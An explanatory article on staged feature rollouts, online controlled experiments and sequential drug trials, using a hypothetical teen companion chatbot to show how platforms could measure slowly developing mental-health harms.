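# Staged rollouts of product features and sequential trials for platform safety

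## Staged release, controlled experiments and drug trials

A staged rollout releases a product feature to successively larger groups of users, with a decision at each step to expand, hold or withdraw it. Online platforms do this to limit the damage from faulty software and to learn whether a change works as intended. The term "sequential trial" comes from medicine, where researchers test a drug in a series of studies, or examine the results of a single study repeatedly while it runs. Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, proposed combining the two practices to improve platform safety. Platforms would add measures of harm, such as short mental health surveys, to the tests they already run on new features. If a test before full release is too small to be conclusive, a controlled test on the live product would follow, "similar to sequential pharmaceutical trials".

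### How platforms test a new feature

Each step of a staged rollout is called a ramp. In a 5% ramp, 5% of users have the feature. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system built at the ride-hailing company Uber. In the paper's example, the feature reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users over five days. If crashes rise or orders fall, the system alerts the developers, who can switch the feature off for everyone.

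A hypothetical app has 100 million monthly users, 10 million of them aged 13 to 17. Its owner wants to add a "companion feature", a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Releasing it to 1% of users would give it to a million people, about 100,000 of them teenagers.

Suppose some of those teenagers then report feeling low. The company could not tell from their reports alone whether the chatbot was responsible, since some teenagers feel low in any month. To find out, it could run a randomised experiment, which software companies call an A/B test. A computer randomly assigns users to a treatment group, which gets the feature, or a control group, which does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start in age, mood, habits and everything else, including things nobody has measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the feature is the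 likely cause.

Online controlled experiments have the same design as what doctors call randomised controlled trials. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) traces both to statistical methods from the early twentieth century. It reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft run over 20,000 experiments a year, though a feature released to 1%, then 5%, then 10% of users may count as one experiment or three. Each experiment commonly includes more than a million users.

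A/B tests and staged rollouts share much of their machinery but serve different purposes. Zhao and colleagues write that a standard A/B test is meant to establish whether a feature succeeds, while rollout monitoring is meant to detect whether it is breaking something. A company can do both at once by running each ramp as an experiment with its own control group.

Any such comparison can produce two kinds of error. The two groups will differ slightly by chance even if the feature does nothing, and a false alarm is mistaking such a difference for a real effect. By convention, experimenters set their threshold so that this happens in 5% of tests of a feature with no effect. The other error is missing a real effect. Power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Experimenters often aim for 80% power, which means they accept missing one such effect in five.

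A test's minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that it can detect with that power, given its size and length. A company that finds no harm has learned little about harms smaller than this. The random error in a comparison of two averages shrinks only with the square root of the number of users, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users, as Kohavi and colleagues point out.

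### The four phases of drug testing

Drug developers also test on small groups before large ones, but they move much more slowly. The typical trial sizes and lengths below come from *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Phase | Typical size | Typical length | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 people | Several months | How much of the drug can people tolerate, and with what side effects? |
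| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does it seem to work, and what are its common short-term risks? |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Do its benefits outweigh its risks? |
| IV | Several thousand patients | Varies | What else does it do, now that it is on the market? |

By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I, 33% from Phase II and 25 to 30% from Phase III, so about 6 or 7 of every 100 that start get through all three. Kohavi and colleagues report that about two-thirds of software experiments at their companies did not improve the measure they were meant to. Failure means something different in each case, because a drug has to show benefit and acceptable safety before doctors may prescribe it widely, whereas a software feature may only need to leave a company's chosen measures no worse.

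Platforms can study far more people than drug developers can, but they do so for far less time. If the companion feature spends one day at a 1% ramp, its users accumulate a million days of exposure in total, or about 2,700 years. That is close to the total for a Phase III trial that follows 3,000 patients for a year. But no user has had the chatbot for more than a day, so a harm that takes months to develop cannot have appeared yet.

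Phase IV is the closest model for a test after full release. It exists because even a large Phase III trial can miss a rare harm. The asthma drug salmeterol is an example. It was already on sale when, according to the FDA, its manufacturer began a 28-week safety trial in July 1996, following concerns about the regular use of drugs of its type. Patients received either salmeterol or a placebo on top of their usual treatment. In *The salmeterol multicenter asthma research trial*, Nelson, Weiss and colleagues report that the trial ended early after an analysis of 26,355 patients. Thirteen patients on salmeterol had died of asthma, compared with three on placebo.

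At that rate, a trial of 3,000 people would have seen about two asthma deaths, far too few to raise suspicion. Even with 26,355 people, the evidence was weak. The trial's primary outcome combined respiratory deaths with life-threatening episodes, and the difference of 50 against 36 could have been due to chance. The estimated increase in asthma deaths was fourfold, but the data were consistent with anything from a 25% increase to a fifteenfold one.

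US drug law does not require a trial after every approval. Under the FDA's *Procedures and Responsibilities for Developing Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* (2009, revised April 2026), the agency can require one on several grounds, including accelerated approval and the need for studies in children. To require one for safety reasons, as with Chantix and Zyban below, it must point to a serious risk that is known, signalled by earlier evidence or suggested by the available data. It must first consider reports of side effects and routine surveillance, then observational studies, in which researchers follow patients without deciding who gets the drug, and it can require a trial only if these would not be enough. That order makes less sense for a platform, which already has the software to assign features at random and, according to Kohavi and colleagues, can run one more experiment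 at close to zero cost.

Trials of this kind can also show that a product is safer than suspected. In 2009 the FDA put its strongest warning on the stop-smoking drugs Chantix and Zyban, after reports of serious changes in patients' mood and behaviour, and required the manufacturers to run a trial (FDA, 2016). The reports could not establish whether the drugs were responsible, because giving up smoking can itself cause low mood. The trial enrolled 8,144 people in 16 countries and assigned them to one of the two drugs, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Among people with no psychiatric diagnosis, 3 to 4% of each group had significant psychiatric side effects. Among people with such a diagnosis, the figure was about 12% on either drug and 9.5% on placebo. The agency judged the risk lower than it had suspected and removed the warning from Chantix in 2016.

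This is probably the closest medical parallel to a platform trial that measures mood, and both have the same difficulty establishing cause. Lonely or unhappy teenagers may be the ones who talk to a companion chatbot most, so without a control group, low mood among heavy users would be weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. Recruiting people with psychiatric histories separately also mattered, because an average over all the patients would have hidden the higher apparent risk in that one group.

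A finding of "no significant increase" does not rule out an increase, however. In 2011 the FDA required new trials of salmeterol and similar drugs, this time in combination with an inhaled steroid (FDA, 2017). The four completed trials covered 41,297 patients, and those in adults and adolescents were large enough to rule out a doubling of serious asthma events. Their pooled estimate was a 10% increase, with a plausible range from a 15% decrease to a 44% increase. The agency removed its strongest warning from the combination products based on this evidence, but noted that the trials were not designed to show that there was no increase at all.

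### Two meanings of "sequential"

In one sense, drug trials are sequential because each phase follows and builds on the last. *Phases of an investigation*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, uses the word this way but allows phases to overlap.

Statisticians use the term "sequential trial" differently, to mean a single trial whose results researchers examine repeatedly as they arrive, with the option of stopping early. An ordinary statistical test is designed to be run once, at the end. If researchers run it every week and stop at the first alarming result, the false alarm rate rises far above 5%, because each test is another opportunity for a false alarm. A sequential test corrects for this by using a stopping boundary, fixed in advance, that requires stronger evidence.

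The salmeterol trial was sequential in both senses, since it followed the trials that had put the drug on the market and ended after an interim analysis. Uber's rollout system similarly moves through stages, and Zhao and colleagues monitor each stage with a sequential test, which they tried out on a week of hourly data. Platforms therefore already have working versions of both methods, which they built to catch crashes, failed logins and lost orders.

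Lubin and Gilbert's comparison with drug trials fits the first meaning best, because they describe a second test that follows an inconclusive one. But they also suggest monthly assessments for products with 100 million users, which would need a sequential test in the statistical sense if each assessment read the same continuing comparison. A platform could adopt either idea alone, by running a six-month trial after release and reading the results once, or by adding harm measures to an ordinary rollout and checking them every week.

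### Acute and structural harm

The kind of trial a platform needs depends on how the harm arises. Lubin and Gilbert define acute harm as injury inflicted over a short period by a discrete act of one person or system on another, such as a threat or harassment. A moderator can check the message against a rule and remove it. Structural harm builds up through repeated exposure and affects a defined population, as when a product gradually worsens teenagers' mental health or lowers trust in institutions. There may be no single item to remove. Every conversation with the companion chatbot could pass a moderator's review while its users, as a group, became more withdrawn than they would otherwise have been. A control group lets the platform estimate how withdrawn they would otherwise have been.

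Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms*, wrote that, so far as they knew, platforms did not regularly or systematically assess their products' effects on mental health. They based their proposal on a contrast with medicine, where a drug reaches more people as evidence of its safety and benefit accumulates. A platform feature, by their account, reaches more people according to its success "on an engagement/profit basis". This contrast is somewhat too sharp, since Uber's system stops a rollout when the app starts crashing, and Lubin and Gilbert cite press reports of companies scaling back harmful features after surveying users. But a slow decline in users' mood, unlike a crash, does not reliably show up within hours or lose the company money. If unhappy users spend more time in the app, the company's usual measures may even improve.

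For the companion feature, two outcomes represent the harms that such measures would miss. The first is teenagers' average score on a short questionnaire about low mood, such as the eight-question PHQ-8, on which a higher score means more symptoms. Every teenager who answers contributes information, even if nothing serious has happened to them. The second is a serious event, such as a hospital admission for self-harm, which happens to 1 teenager in 10,000 each month without the feature. The event is sudden, but the harm is structural if months of conversations with the chatbot make such events more common.

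At that rate, the app's 10 million teenagers would have 1,000 serious events a month without the chatbot. If the chatbot raised the rate by a fifth, its full release would add 200 a month. In a 1% ramp, with 100,000 teenagers each in the treatment and control groups, the same increase would mean about 12 events a month in the treatment group and 10 in the control group. Counts that small commonly vary by three or so by chance, so the company would have no reason to pause the rollout.

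## How a feature is released to a growing share of users

In a 1% ramp of the companion feature, the company gives the chatbot to some users and withholds it from others who have the same version of the app. Developers do this with a feature flag, a setting that the program checks before it runs a piece of code. The new code runs for users whose flag is on, and everyone else gets the old code. Developers can therefore put the chatbot on every phone while it is hidden, then turn it on or off without asking anyone to install an update.

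*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash has over 56,000 flags and creates about 2,300 more each month. Old flags can be dangerous. One trading firm reused an old flag, which set off 45 minutes of unintended trades that cost it about $460 million. If nobody has changed a flag for 90 days, DoorDash classes it as stale and asks its creator to remove it, unless the flag is on a list of exceptions. A company that wanted to compare users with and without the chatbot for six months would need such an exception, because removing the flag would end the comparison.

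### Assigning users at random

A flag should give each user the same result every time they open the app, or the chatbot would appear in some sessions and not in others. It also has to split users randomly. A flag can do both by using a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a user's ID into a number that looks random but never changes for that ID.

Suppose the app feeds each user's ID and the feature's name into a hash function and gets a number from 0 to 99. Each number covers about 1% of users. In a 1% ramp, users with number 0 get the chatbot and users with number 99 form the control group. In a 5% ramp, the groups are numbers 0 to 4 and 95 to 99. Everyone who already had the chatbot keeps it, and nobody leaves the control group until the final stage. Including the feature's name reshuffles users for each feature, so the same people don't always go first.

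The table gives the full five-day Uber example from Zhao and colleagues, with the number of teenagers who would have the companion feature at each stage.

| Day | Treatment group | Control group | Everyone else | Teenagers with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 500,000 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2 million |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5 million |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 million |

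Users in the "Everyone else" group have the old version, as the control group does, but the analysts leave their data out. During each stage, a sequential test compares users who have the new feature with the control group on measures such as the share of sessions with a successful login, an order or a crash. If a measure gets significantly worse, the developers can revert the feature by turning off its flag. Otherwise, they either expand the rollout or keep it at its current size until they have more data.

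On the fifth day the control group gets the chatbot too, so the comparison ends before any teenager has had it for more than four days.

### Why the two groups are the same size

In the early stages of a rollout, Uber's analysts leave most users out of the analysis so that the groups they compare are equal in size. Zhao and colleagues explain that equal groups avoid Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every part of the data reverses when the parts are combined.

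Suppose the company asks a million teenagers about low mood on a Friday, when 1% of users have the chatbot, and another million on the Saturday, when 50% have it. Everyone without the chatbot is in the control group. Low mood is more common on school days, and the chatbot raises its rate by one percentage point on both days.

| | Low mood with the chatbot | Low mood without it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday (1% ramp) | 2,100 of 10,000 (21%) | 198,000 of 990,000 (20%) |
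| Saturday (50% ramp) | 55,000 of 500,000 (11%) | 50,000 of 500,000 (10%) |
| Both days together | 57,100 of 510,000 (11.2%) | 248,000 of 1,490,000 (16.6%) |

The chatbot did harm on each day, but the combined figures make it look strongly beneficial because nearly all the answers from its users came on Saturday, when teenagers were happier anyway. If the company had used a control group of only 10,000 on Friday, the combined figure without the chatbot would have been 10.2%, and the combined figures would have shown the true difference of one point.

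This mistake is easy to make. Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009) write in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* that it was discovered during gradual ramps at Microsoft. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) demonstrates a related bias by simulating 2 million visitors to a fantasy football site. Frequent visitors to the site tend to arrive early in the week. An experimenter who shows a new version to 10% of visitors all week correctly rejects it, but one who raises the share to 50% halfway through the week adopts it by mistake.

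The blog's remedy is to calculate each group's average separately for each period, then weight each period by the number of users who arrived in it. In the example above, the two days count equally, so the averages are 16% with the chatbot and 15% without. This method can use everyone's data. In a 1% ramp, using the other 99% of users as the control group makes the random error about 30% smaller than using an equal group of 1%. That reduction would be useful when a harm is hard to detect.

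### LinkedIn's four phases

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes LinkedIn's system at a time when the company was running over 5,000 experiments a year. An average experiment went through four stages, called ramps, of about six days each. Staff chose the ramps, and in 2015 they used more than 300 different sequences. They spent about as long at 5% of users as at 50%. Xu and colleagues considered this a waste of time because small ramps give such poor measurements.

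If a share *q* of users has the feature and everyone else is in the control group, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)). Variance is the square of the typical random error. The expression equals about 101 at a 1% ramp, 21 at 5% and 4 at 50%, its lowest value. The random error at 1% is therefore five times as large as at 50%, or seven times if the control group is also only 1%. LinkedIn's framework builds a rollout around the 50% ramp:

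1. Early ramps limit the damage from a bad feature. Xu and colleagues advise experimenters to expand as soon as the risk looks small, without waiting for a statistically significant result.
2. The 50% ramp measures the feature's effect. It lasts at least a week, because a single day's data would mostly reflect heavy users, and longer if the novelty of a feature needs time to wear off.
3. Optional ramps above 50%, such as 75%, test whether the servers can handle the traffic. Each takes a day or less.
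4. An optional long-term holdout keeps about 5% of users without the feature, usually for over a month.

Keeping a change at a small share of users can do more damage than expanding it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Two days at 50% of users would be enough to detect the drop, but two weeks at 10% would not. The longer test also exposes users to more of the bad change, equivalent to 1.4 days for the whole user base instead of one.

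The same arithmetic applies to harms that appear immediately. But a two-day test on 50% of users would not detect low mood that takes months to develop, and it would expose 5 million teenagers to the chatbot. Xu and colleagues observe that running an experiment beyond a week adds little precision, but this is a reason to stop early only if the effect isn't still growing.

### Expanding by time, power or risk

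Zhao and colleagues compare three rules for deciding when and how far to expand a rollout. A time-based rule moves to the next stage on schedule unless there is an alert. A power-based rule sizes each increase so that the test can detect a given change by a deadline, such as a 2% change within a week with 80% power. If the results so far suggest a larger change, the rule expands the rollout less, because a smaller group is enough to confirm it.

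A risk-based rule expands as fast as possible while limiting the chance of a large loss:

Pr(*N* × *δ* ≤ −*C* | data) ≤ *R*

Here *N* is the number of users who have the feature, and *δ* is the true change it causes in a measure such as the share of users who place an order. *C* is the largest acceptable number of lost customers, and *R* is the highest acceptable probability of losing that many or more. The system uses the data so far and a cautious starting assumption to estimate how likely each value of *δ* is, then finds the largest *N* that satisfies the inequality.

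Suppose 70% of the companion app's users normally return the next day, and the company will accept a 10% chance of losing 10,000 or more of them. After a 1% ramp with a million users in each group, the rule would allow about 12 million treated users in total if both groups returned at the same rate, or about 5.5 million if the return rate were 0.1 percentage points lower with the chatbot. Both figures ignore any starting assumption.

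Zhao and colleagues compared the rules by splitting a week of real data at random 200 times and adding an artificial change, averaging 5%, to the treatment group. They also ran the rules on splits with no added change to see how quickly each would release a harmless feature.

| Rule | Average time to detect the change | Average time to release a harmless feature | Runs exceeding the acceptable loss |
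|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slower (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%) | 58 hours | 67 hours | 12% |
| Time-based, faster (1%, 10%, 20%, 50%) | 52 hours | 63 hours | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 hours | 60 hours | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 hours | 52 hours | 12% |

All the rules detected the change in at least 97% of runs. The risk-based rule was the fastest in both situations, though Zhao and colleagues caution that the order could change in other settings. They recommend starting with the time-based rule, which is simpler and which they consider safe enough for most business purposes. They tested the rules on a fairly large change that was present from the first hour, so their results don't show how the rules handle harms that build up.

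A company could also apply the risk inequality to harm. Suppose it will accept a 10% chance of causing 20 or more extra serious events a month among teenagers. After a month at a 1% ramp, with ten such events in each group, the company could give the chatbot to roughly 350,000 teenagers under the rule, or 3.5% of them. The events are so rare that a month of reassuring data still leaves a lot of uncertainty, so the rollout would take far longer than five days.

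LinkedIn's rule multiplies the relative change in a measure by the share of traffic that the feature affects and by the share of users in the proposed ramp. The ramp can go ahead if the resulting score is below a fixed tolerance. At a 50% ramp, a 5% deterioration scores 2.5% if it affects all users, but 0.25% if it affects only teenagers and they make up a tenth of users. The formula sets minimum values for both shares, so severe harm to a small group still has some weight.

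Two other features of the rule favour speed. Xu and colleagues cap the chance of wrongly approving a risky ramp at 20% and of wrongly blocking a safe one at 1%, arguing that LinkedIn can spot bad experiments quickly. If the evidence is still inconclusive after seven days, the system recommends expanding anyway, whereas a drug regulator would normally respond to inconclusive safety evidence by asking for more. Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments under the rule. The system flagged 29% as too risky, and the other 71% reached the 50% ramp in about half the original time.

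### A risk budget for the whole release

Losses that are acceptable at each stage of a release can add up to an unacceptable total. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) therefore proposes a single budget for the entire release. The company sets the total loss it will accept across all treated users and a small probability of exceeding it. Losses while 5% of users have the feature leave less of the budget for the 20% stage. If the company accepts a 5% chance of exceeding the budget over five stages, each stage can have about a 1% chance, since 1 − 0.99⁵ is about 5%. An algorithm then finds the largest treatment group, up to 50% of users, that stays within this limit.

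In simulations with a 5% tolerance, the method exceeded its budget in only about 1.2% of runs when the feature's effect stayed the same. It failed when the effect kept getting worse, because it set the size of each stage from the results of earlier ones. Li and colleagues expected this failure, which is a serious limitation for structural harm. If the chatbot did little damage in its first week and much more in its tenth, the early results would justify too large an expansion.

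Li and colleagues also examined a six-stage release at LinkedIn for which the data scientists had not set an explicit budget. The data scientists' schedule roughly matched one the algorithm produced, which suggests that the risks a company was implicitly accepting could be inferred from its past rollouts.

A more recent proposal from Meta covers changes that are not meant to affect users, such as moving code to a new system. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, write that most experiment systems approve such a change if the results show no significant difference. This makes a change easiest to approve when there is the least data. Their alternative borrows from the way Phase I drug trials limit harm as they raise the dose. They calculate a change's expected loss, which is the probability that it is harmful multiplied by the average harm if it is. In their example,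 an expected loss above 1% blocks the change, and one between 0.3% and 1% triggers a review.

When the estimated effect is zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 times the standard error (the typical size of the random error). With a standard error of 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.2% and the change can launch. With a standard error of 1%, the change needs a review, and with 3%, the system blocks it. The usual rule would approve all three. Alcain and colleagues chose their thresholds to match an expert committee's decisions on only 17 experiments, so the exact numbers are weakly supported, but the method is right to treat missing evidence as a risk.

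### Microsoft's rings

Microsoft also controls which users get a feature first. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes releasing a feature through a series of groups called rings, with a randomised experiment inside each one. Guardrail metrics, which a feature must not worsen even if it achieves its main goal, include crashes, loading time and page views.

| Ring | Users | Length | Main condition for moving on |
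|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfood: developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to 1 week | People use the feature, and no serious fault moves a guardrail metric by more than about 10% |
| Internal: other staff | Hundreds to thousands | Up to 1 week | No serious fault, and no fall in use of the product |
| Insiders: outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2 to 4 weeks | Direct measures of the feature improve, and others do not worsen |
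| Production: the general public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2 to 4 weeks or longer | The feature improves a measure of success |

The early rings protect the public from the worst faults, but their members are not typical users. None of the employees testing the companion feature would be 13, so the first evidence about young teenagers would come from a later ring.

Xia and colleagues examined hundreds of these rollouts for Microsoft Office in 2018. In the two staff rings, 35% of the rollouts significantly changed a guardrail metric, and 79% of those did so within three days. Most of these changes were between 10% and 50%. They write that without a control group, a company can reliably detect only changes of about 10% or more, and usually more slowly.

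They also estimated that extending these tests from 7 to 14 days would reveal a new guardrail problem in only 3% of rollouts. They assumed each effect would stay the same size in the second week and the test would gain 20% more users. The estimate supports a seven-day limit for crashes, but it cannot show that slowly developing harms are rare, because it assumes effects do not grow.

Experiments can be more informative than user comments during a rollout. Microsoft tested a new default view for Word on Android phones, and most people who gave feedback liked it. The experiment found that engagement rose among the roughly 30% of users who created or edited documents but fell among those who only read them. Microsoft then redesigned the feature.

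### What the checks measure

The LinkedIn, Uber and Microsoft papers describe practice in 2018 and 2019, and recent accounts suggest that companies have since automated more of the work. A 2026 OpenAI job advertisement, *Product Manager, Statsig*, describes a team that runs experiments and rollouts for ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and other products. OpenAI also offers a plugin that lets developers expand an experiment to 50%, or turn a feature on for everyone, by asking Codex in ordinary language. In *AgentX* (2026), an AI agent reads the results of tests on a recommendation system and decides whether to keep, extend or discard each change, but the case goes to a person if a guardrail metric gets worse.

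*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that every change to code or settings at Meta must pass automatic health checks. The checks usually compare computers that have received the change with similar ones that have not, and most production systems undo the change if a check fails. By default, the checks cover processor and memory use, crashes and errors. Over one year, Meta cut the rate of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7%. KL and colleagues call some faults "slow burns" because they become visible only after hours of traffic, though that is still far shorter than months of conversations with a chatbot.

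The usual tests can miss a decline in an AI product's quality. In March 2026 a bug in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, caused its AI model to repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that code reviews, automated tests and use by staff all failed to catch the bug. Users complained of a general decline, but two other changes were affecting different groups at different times, and the company at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts and longer waiting periods for changes that might make the model less capable.

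These systems are good at finding crashes, failed logins, lost orders and slow pages if the fault is large enough and appears quickly. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes research on staged releases as concerned with engagement or system metrics. The measures listed in the Uber, Microsoft, Meta and *AgentX* papers do not include users' mood, sleep or loneliness. Companies may study these separately, but under their published rules a problem with any of them would not stop a rollout.

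Making a measure of harm optional might have little effect. KL and colleagues found that most teams at Meta never changed the default checks on their services, and that improving the defaults did more good overall than helping teams write their own checks. If product teams behave the same way, the measure would need to be on by default to affect most releases.

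## Release by country, age group and type of account

In the rollouts described so far, companies choose the first users at random. Companies also choose them deliberately, by releasing a feature in one country, to adults only or to approved customers. Uber combines the two methods. In a sample rollout that Zhao and colleagues describe, an engineer limits the feature to US users with one version of the Android app, and the system then randomises among those users. The results would be good evidence about US Android users but weak evidence about anyone else.

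Zhao and colleagues recommend a staged rollout even for a feature that has passed its A/B test, because a release can still be risky after a sound experiment. If a company tests a feature in a couple of cities and then releases it in every city, most of the people who receive it live in cities outside the test.

The owner of the companion feature might start in a small English-speaking country. Its developers have probably tested the chatbot most in English, and a failure in a small market costs less money and attracts less bad publicity. A company may also begin where it needs no legal approval, or limit a launch to a few countries, as TikTok did when it brought its Lite app to France and Spain before the rest of the European Union. A company worried about children may begin with adults.

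These choices also mean that the first users differ from later ones. A chatbot that recognises signs of distress in English may miss them in Tamil. A country with strict age checks will have fewer 12-year-olds posing as 15-year-olds. Adults may treat the chatbot as a novelty, while some lonely teenagers come to depend on it.

Facebook, for example, opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) gives three likely reasons for the gradual expansion: Facebook had few servers, wanted to seem exclusive, and wanted a high share of its users to know each other offline. The first colleges to get it were larger and more selective than later ones and had wealthier students. Those students also reported worse mental health before Facebook arrived, so anyone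 who simply compared colleges with and without the site would have blamed Facebook for a difference that already existed.

### Difference-in-differences

Researchers can often correct for such a difference if they have measurements from before the release. Suppose the company gives the chatbot to every teenager in one country and surveys teenagers there and in a neighbouring country about low mood, before the launch and again three months later.

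| | Low mood before | Low mood after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch country | 18% | 21% | +3 points |
| Comparison country | 15% | 17% | +2 points |
| Difference | 3 points | 4 points | +1 point |

Comparing the countries only in the second survey would put the chatbot's effect at 4 points, but 3 of those points were there before the launch. Using only the change in the launch country would put it at 3 points, but low mood also rose by 2 points where nobody had the chatbot. Subtracting that 2-point rise from the 3-point rise removes both errors and leaves an estimated effect of 1 point. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

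The estimate depends mainly on the assumption of parallel trends, which here means that low mood in the launch country would also have risen by 2 points without the chatbot. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether low mood in the two countries moved together in earlier years, which makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it. If school exams in the launch country took place just before the second survey and raised low mood by a point, the chatbot's real effect would be zero. The assumption is especially doubtful if the company chose the country because of a trend, such as a rapid rise in the time teenagers spend on their phones.

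The company would learn more by adding countries than by surveying more teenagers in the same two. With 100,000 answers behind each of the four percentages, the standard error from sampling would be only about 0.24 points, so a 1-point effect would look highly significant. But if the gap in low mood between the two countries often changes by a point for unrelated reasons, the result is weak evidence of harm.

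### Synthetic controls

Sometimes no single country has followed the same path as the launch country, but a weighted average of several has. Researchers call this average a synthetic control. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country, which they compared with a weighted average of other Spanish regions.

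In the next table, the chatbot is released in the launch country in the fourth year. Neither of the other two countries matches the launch country well on its own, but an average weighted 75% to country X and 25% to country Y matches its first three years exactly.

| Low mood | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch country | 17% | 18% | 18% | 21% |
| Country X | 16% | 18% | 16% | 19% |
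| Country Y | 20% | 18% | 24% | 23% |
| 75% X and 25% Y | 17% | 18% | 18% | 20% |

The blend reaches 20% in the fourth year, so the estimated effect is 1 point. A difference-in-differences estimate using only country X would have been zero, and one using only country Y would have been 4 points. A company that could choose its comparison country after seeing the data could therefore choose the result it preferred. The synthetic control makes this harder because the earlier years determine the weights.

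With dozens of countries to choose from and only three earlier years to match, some blend of countries will fit the launch country well by luck. Researchers can test for this by repeating the calculation for each country that did not get the chatbot, as if it had. If several of these countries show an apparent harm as large as the launch country's, the estimate is probably noise. With 19 comparison countries, the launch country would have a one in 20 chance of showing the largest apparent harm even if the chatbot had no effect.

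### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Braghieri and colleagues applied difference-in-differences to Facebook's spread. They reconstructed the dates on which 775 colleges got access, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the newest colleges. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to the National College Health Assessment, a survey that participating colleges ran twice a year, from spring 2000 to spring 2008. The survey covered symptoms such as hopelessness, severe depression and suicidal thoughts, as well as diagnoses and treatment.

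Their basic model can be written, without its control variables, as:

*Y* = *college* + *wave* + *β* × *Facebook* + *error*

*Y* is a student's score on an index of poor mental health. The *college* term accounts for lasting differences between colleges, and the *wave* term for anything that affected all students at the time of a given survey. *Facebook* equals 1 if the student's college had access and 0 otherwise, and *β* is the estimated effect of Facebook's arrival.

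In Braghieri and colleagues' preferred analysis, *β* was 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. They equate this to a 2-percentage-point increase in the share of students with depression, from a starting level of 25%, or about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness. In that group, diagnoses of depression and the use of therapy and antidepressants also rose.

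The evidence for parallel trends is fairly good. In the semesters before Facebook arrived at a college, mental health there was not already worsening relative to other colleges. Allowing each group of colleges its own linear trend lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.077. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had enrolled in different years and so had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time. That comparison does not require parallel trends across colleges, and it too suggested that harm increased with exposure.

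When harm grows with length of access, a standard analysis of any staged release can underestimate it. Suppose Facebook adds 1 point of harm in a student's first semester of access and a second point in the next. College A gets it in spring and college B in autumn. Between spring and autumn, harm rises from 0 to 1 at B and from 1 to 2 at A. A standard analysis that uses A as a comparison for B finds the same change at both and estimates an effect of zero. Newer methods avoid this by comparing colleges that have just gained access only with colleges that don't have it yet. In this study, the effect grew over time under all four of the newer methods but was roughly flat under the standard one. The comparison ends when the last college joins, so the newer methods could estimate the effect for only two semesters after the one in which Facebook arrived.

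The study has other limits. On average, only 37% of the students approached answered the survey. It did not ask whether they used Facebook, so the estimate covers whole campuses, including people who never joined. About 85% of students at colleges with access had an account. The study covers Facebook in the mid-2000s, when it was a site for college students and lacked many of its later features. Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. This figure is much less certain than the main result because it assumes that the harm does not build up with exposure, while their own findings suggest that it does.

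The study appeared 18 years after Facebook opened at Harvard. It was possible only because colleges had been surveying their students for other reasons and Facebook happened to publish its launch dates. A platform that recorded its launch dates and surveyed teenagers before and after each launch could produce similar estimates within months.

### The Explore test in six countries

In October 2017 Facebook began a test in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. It moved unpaid posts by news outlets, businesses and public figures out of the main News Feed and into a separate feed called Explore. The main feed kept posts by friends and family, along with paid posts. Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook expected the test to last for months and had no plans for a global test.

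News outlets lost readers almost at once. Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017) reported that traffic had fallen by 66% at Soy502, one of Guatemala's biggest news sites, and 57% at Nómada, a smaller Guatemalan magazine. Facebook had warned Soy502 in advance, but the chief executive of the Cambodian site Khmerload, In Vichet, learned that the test affected Cambodia from press coverage two days after it began.

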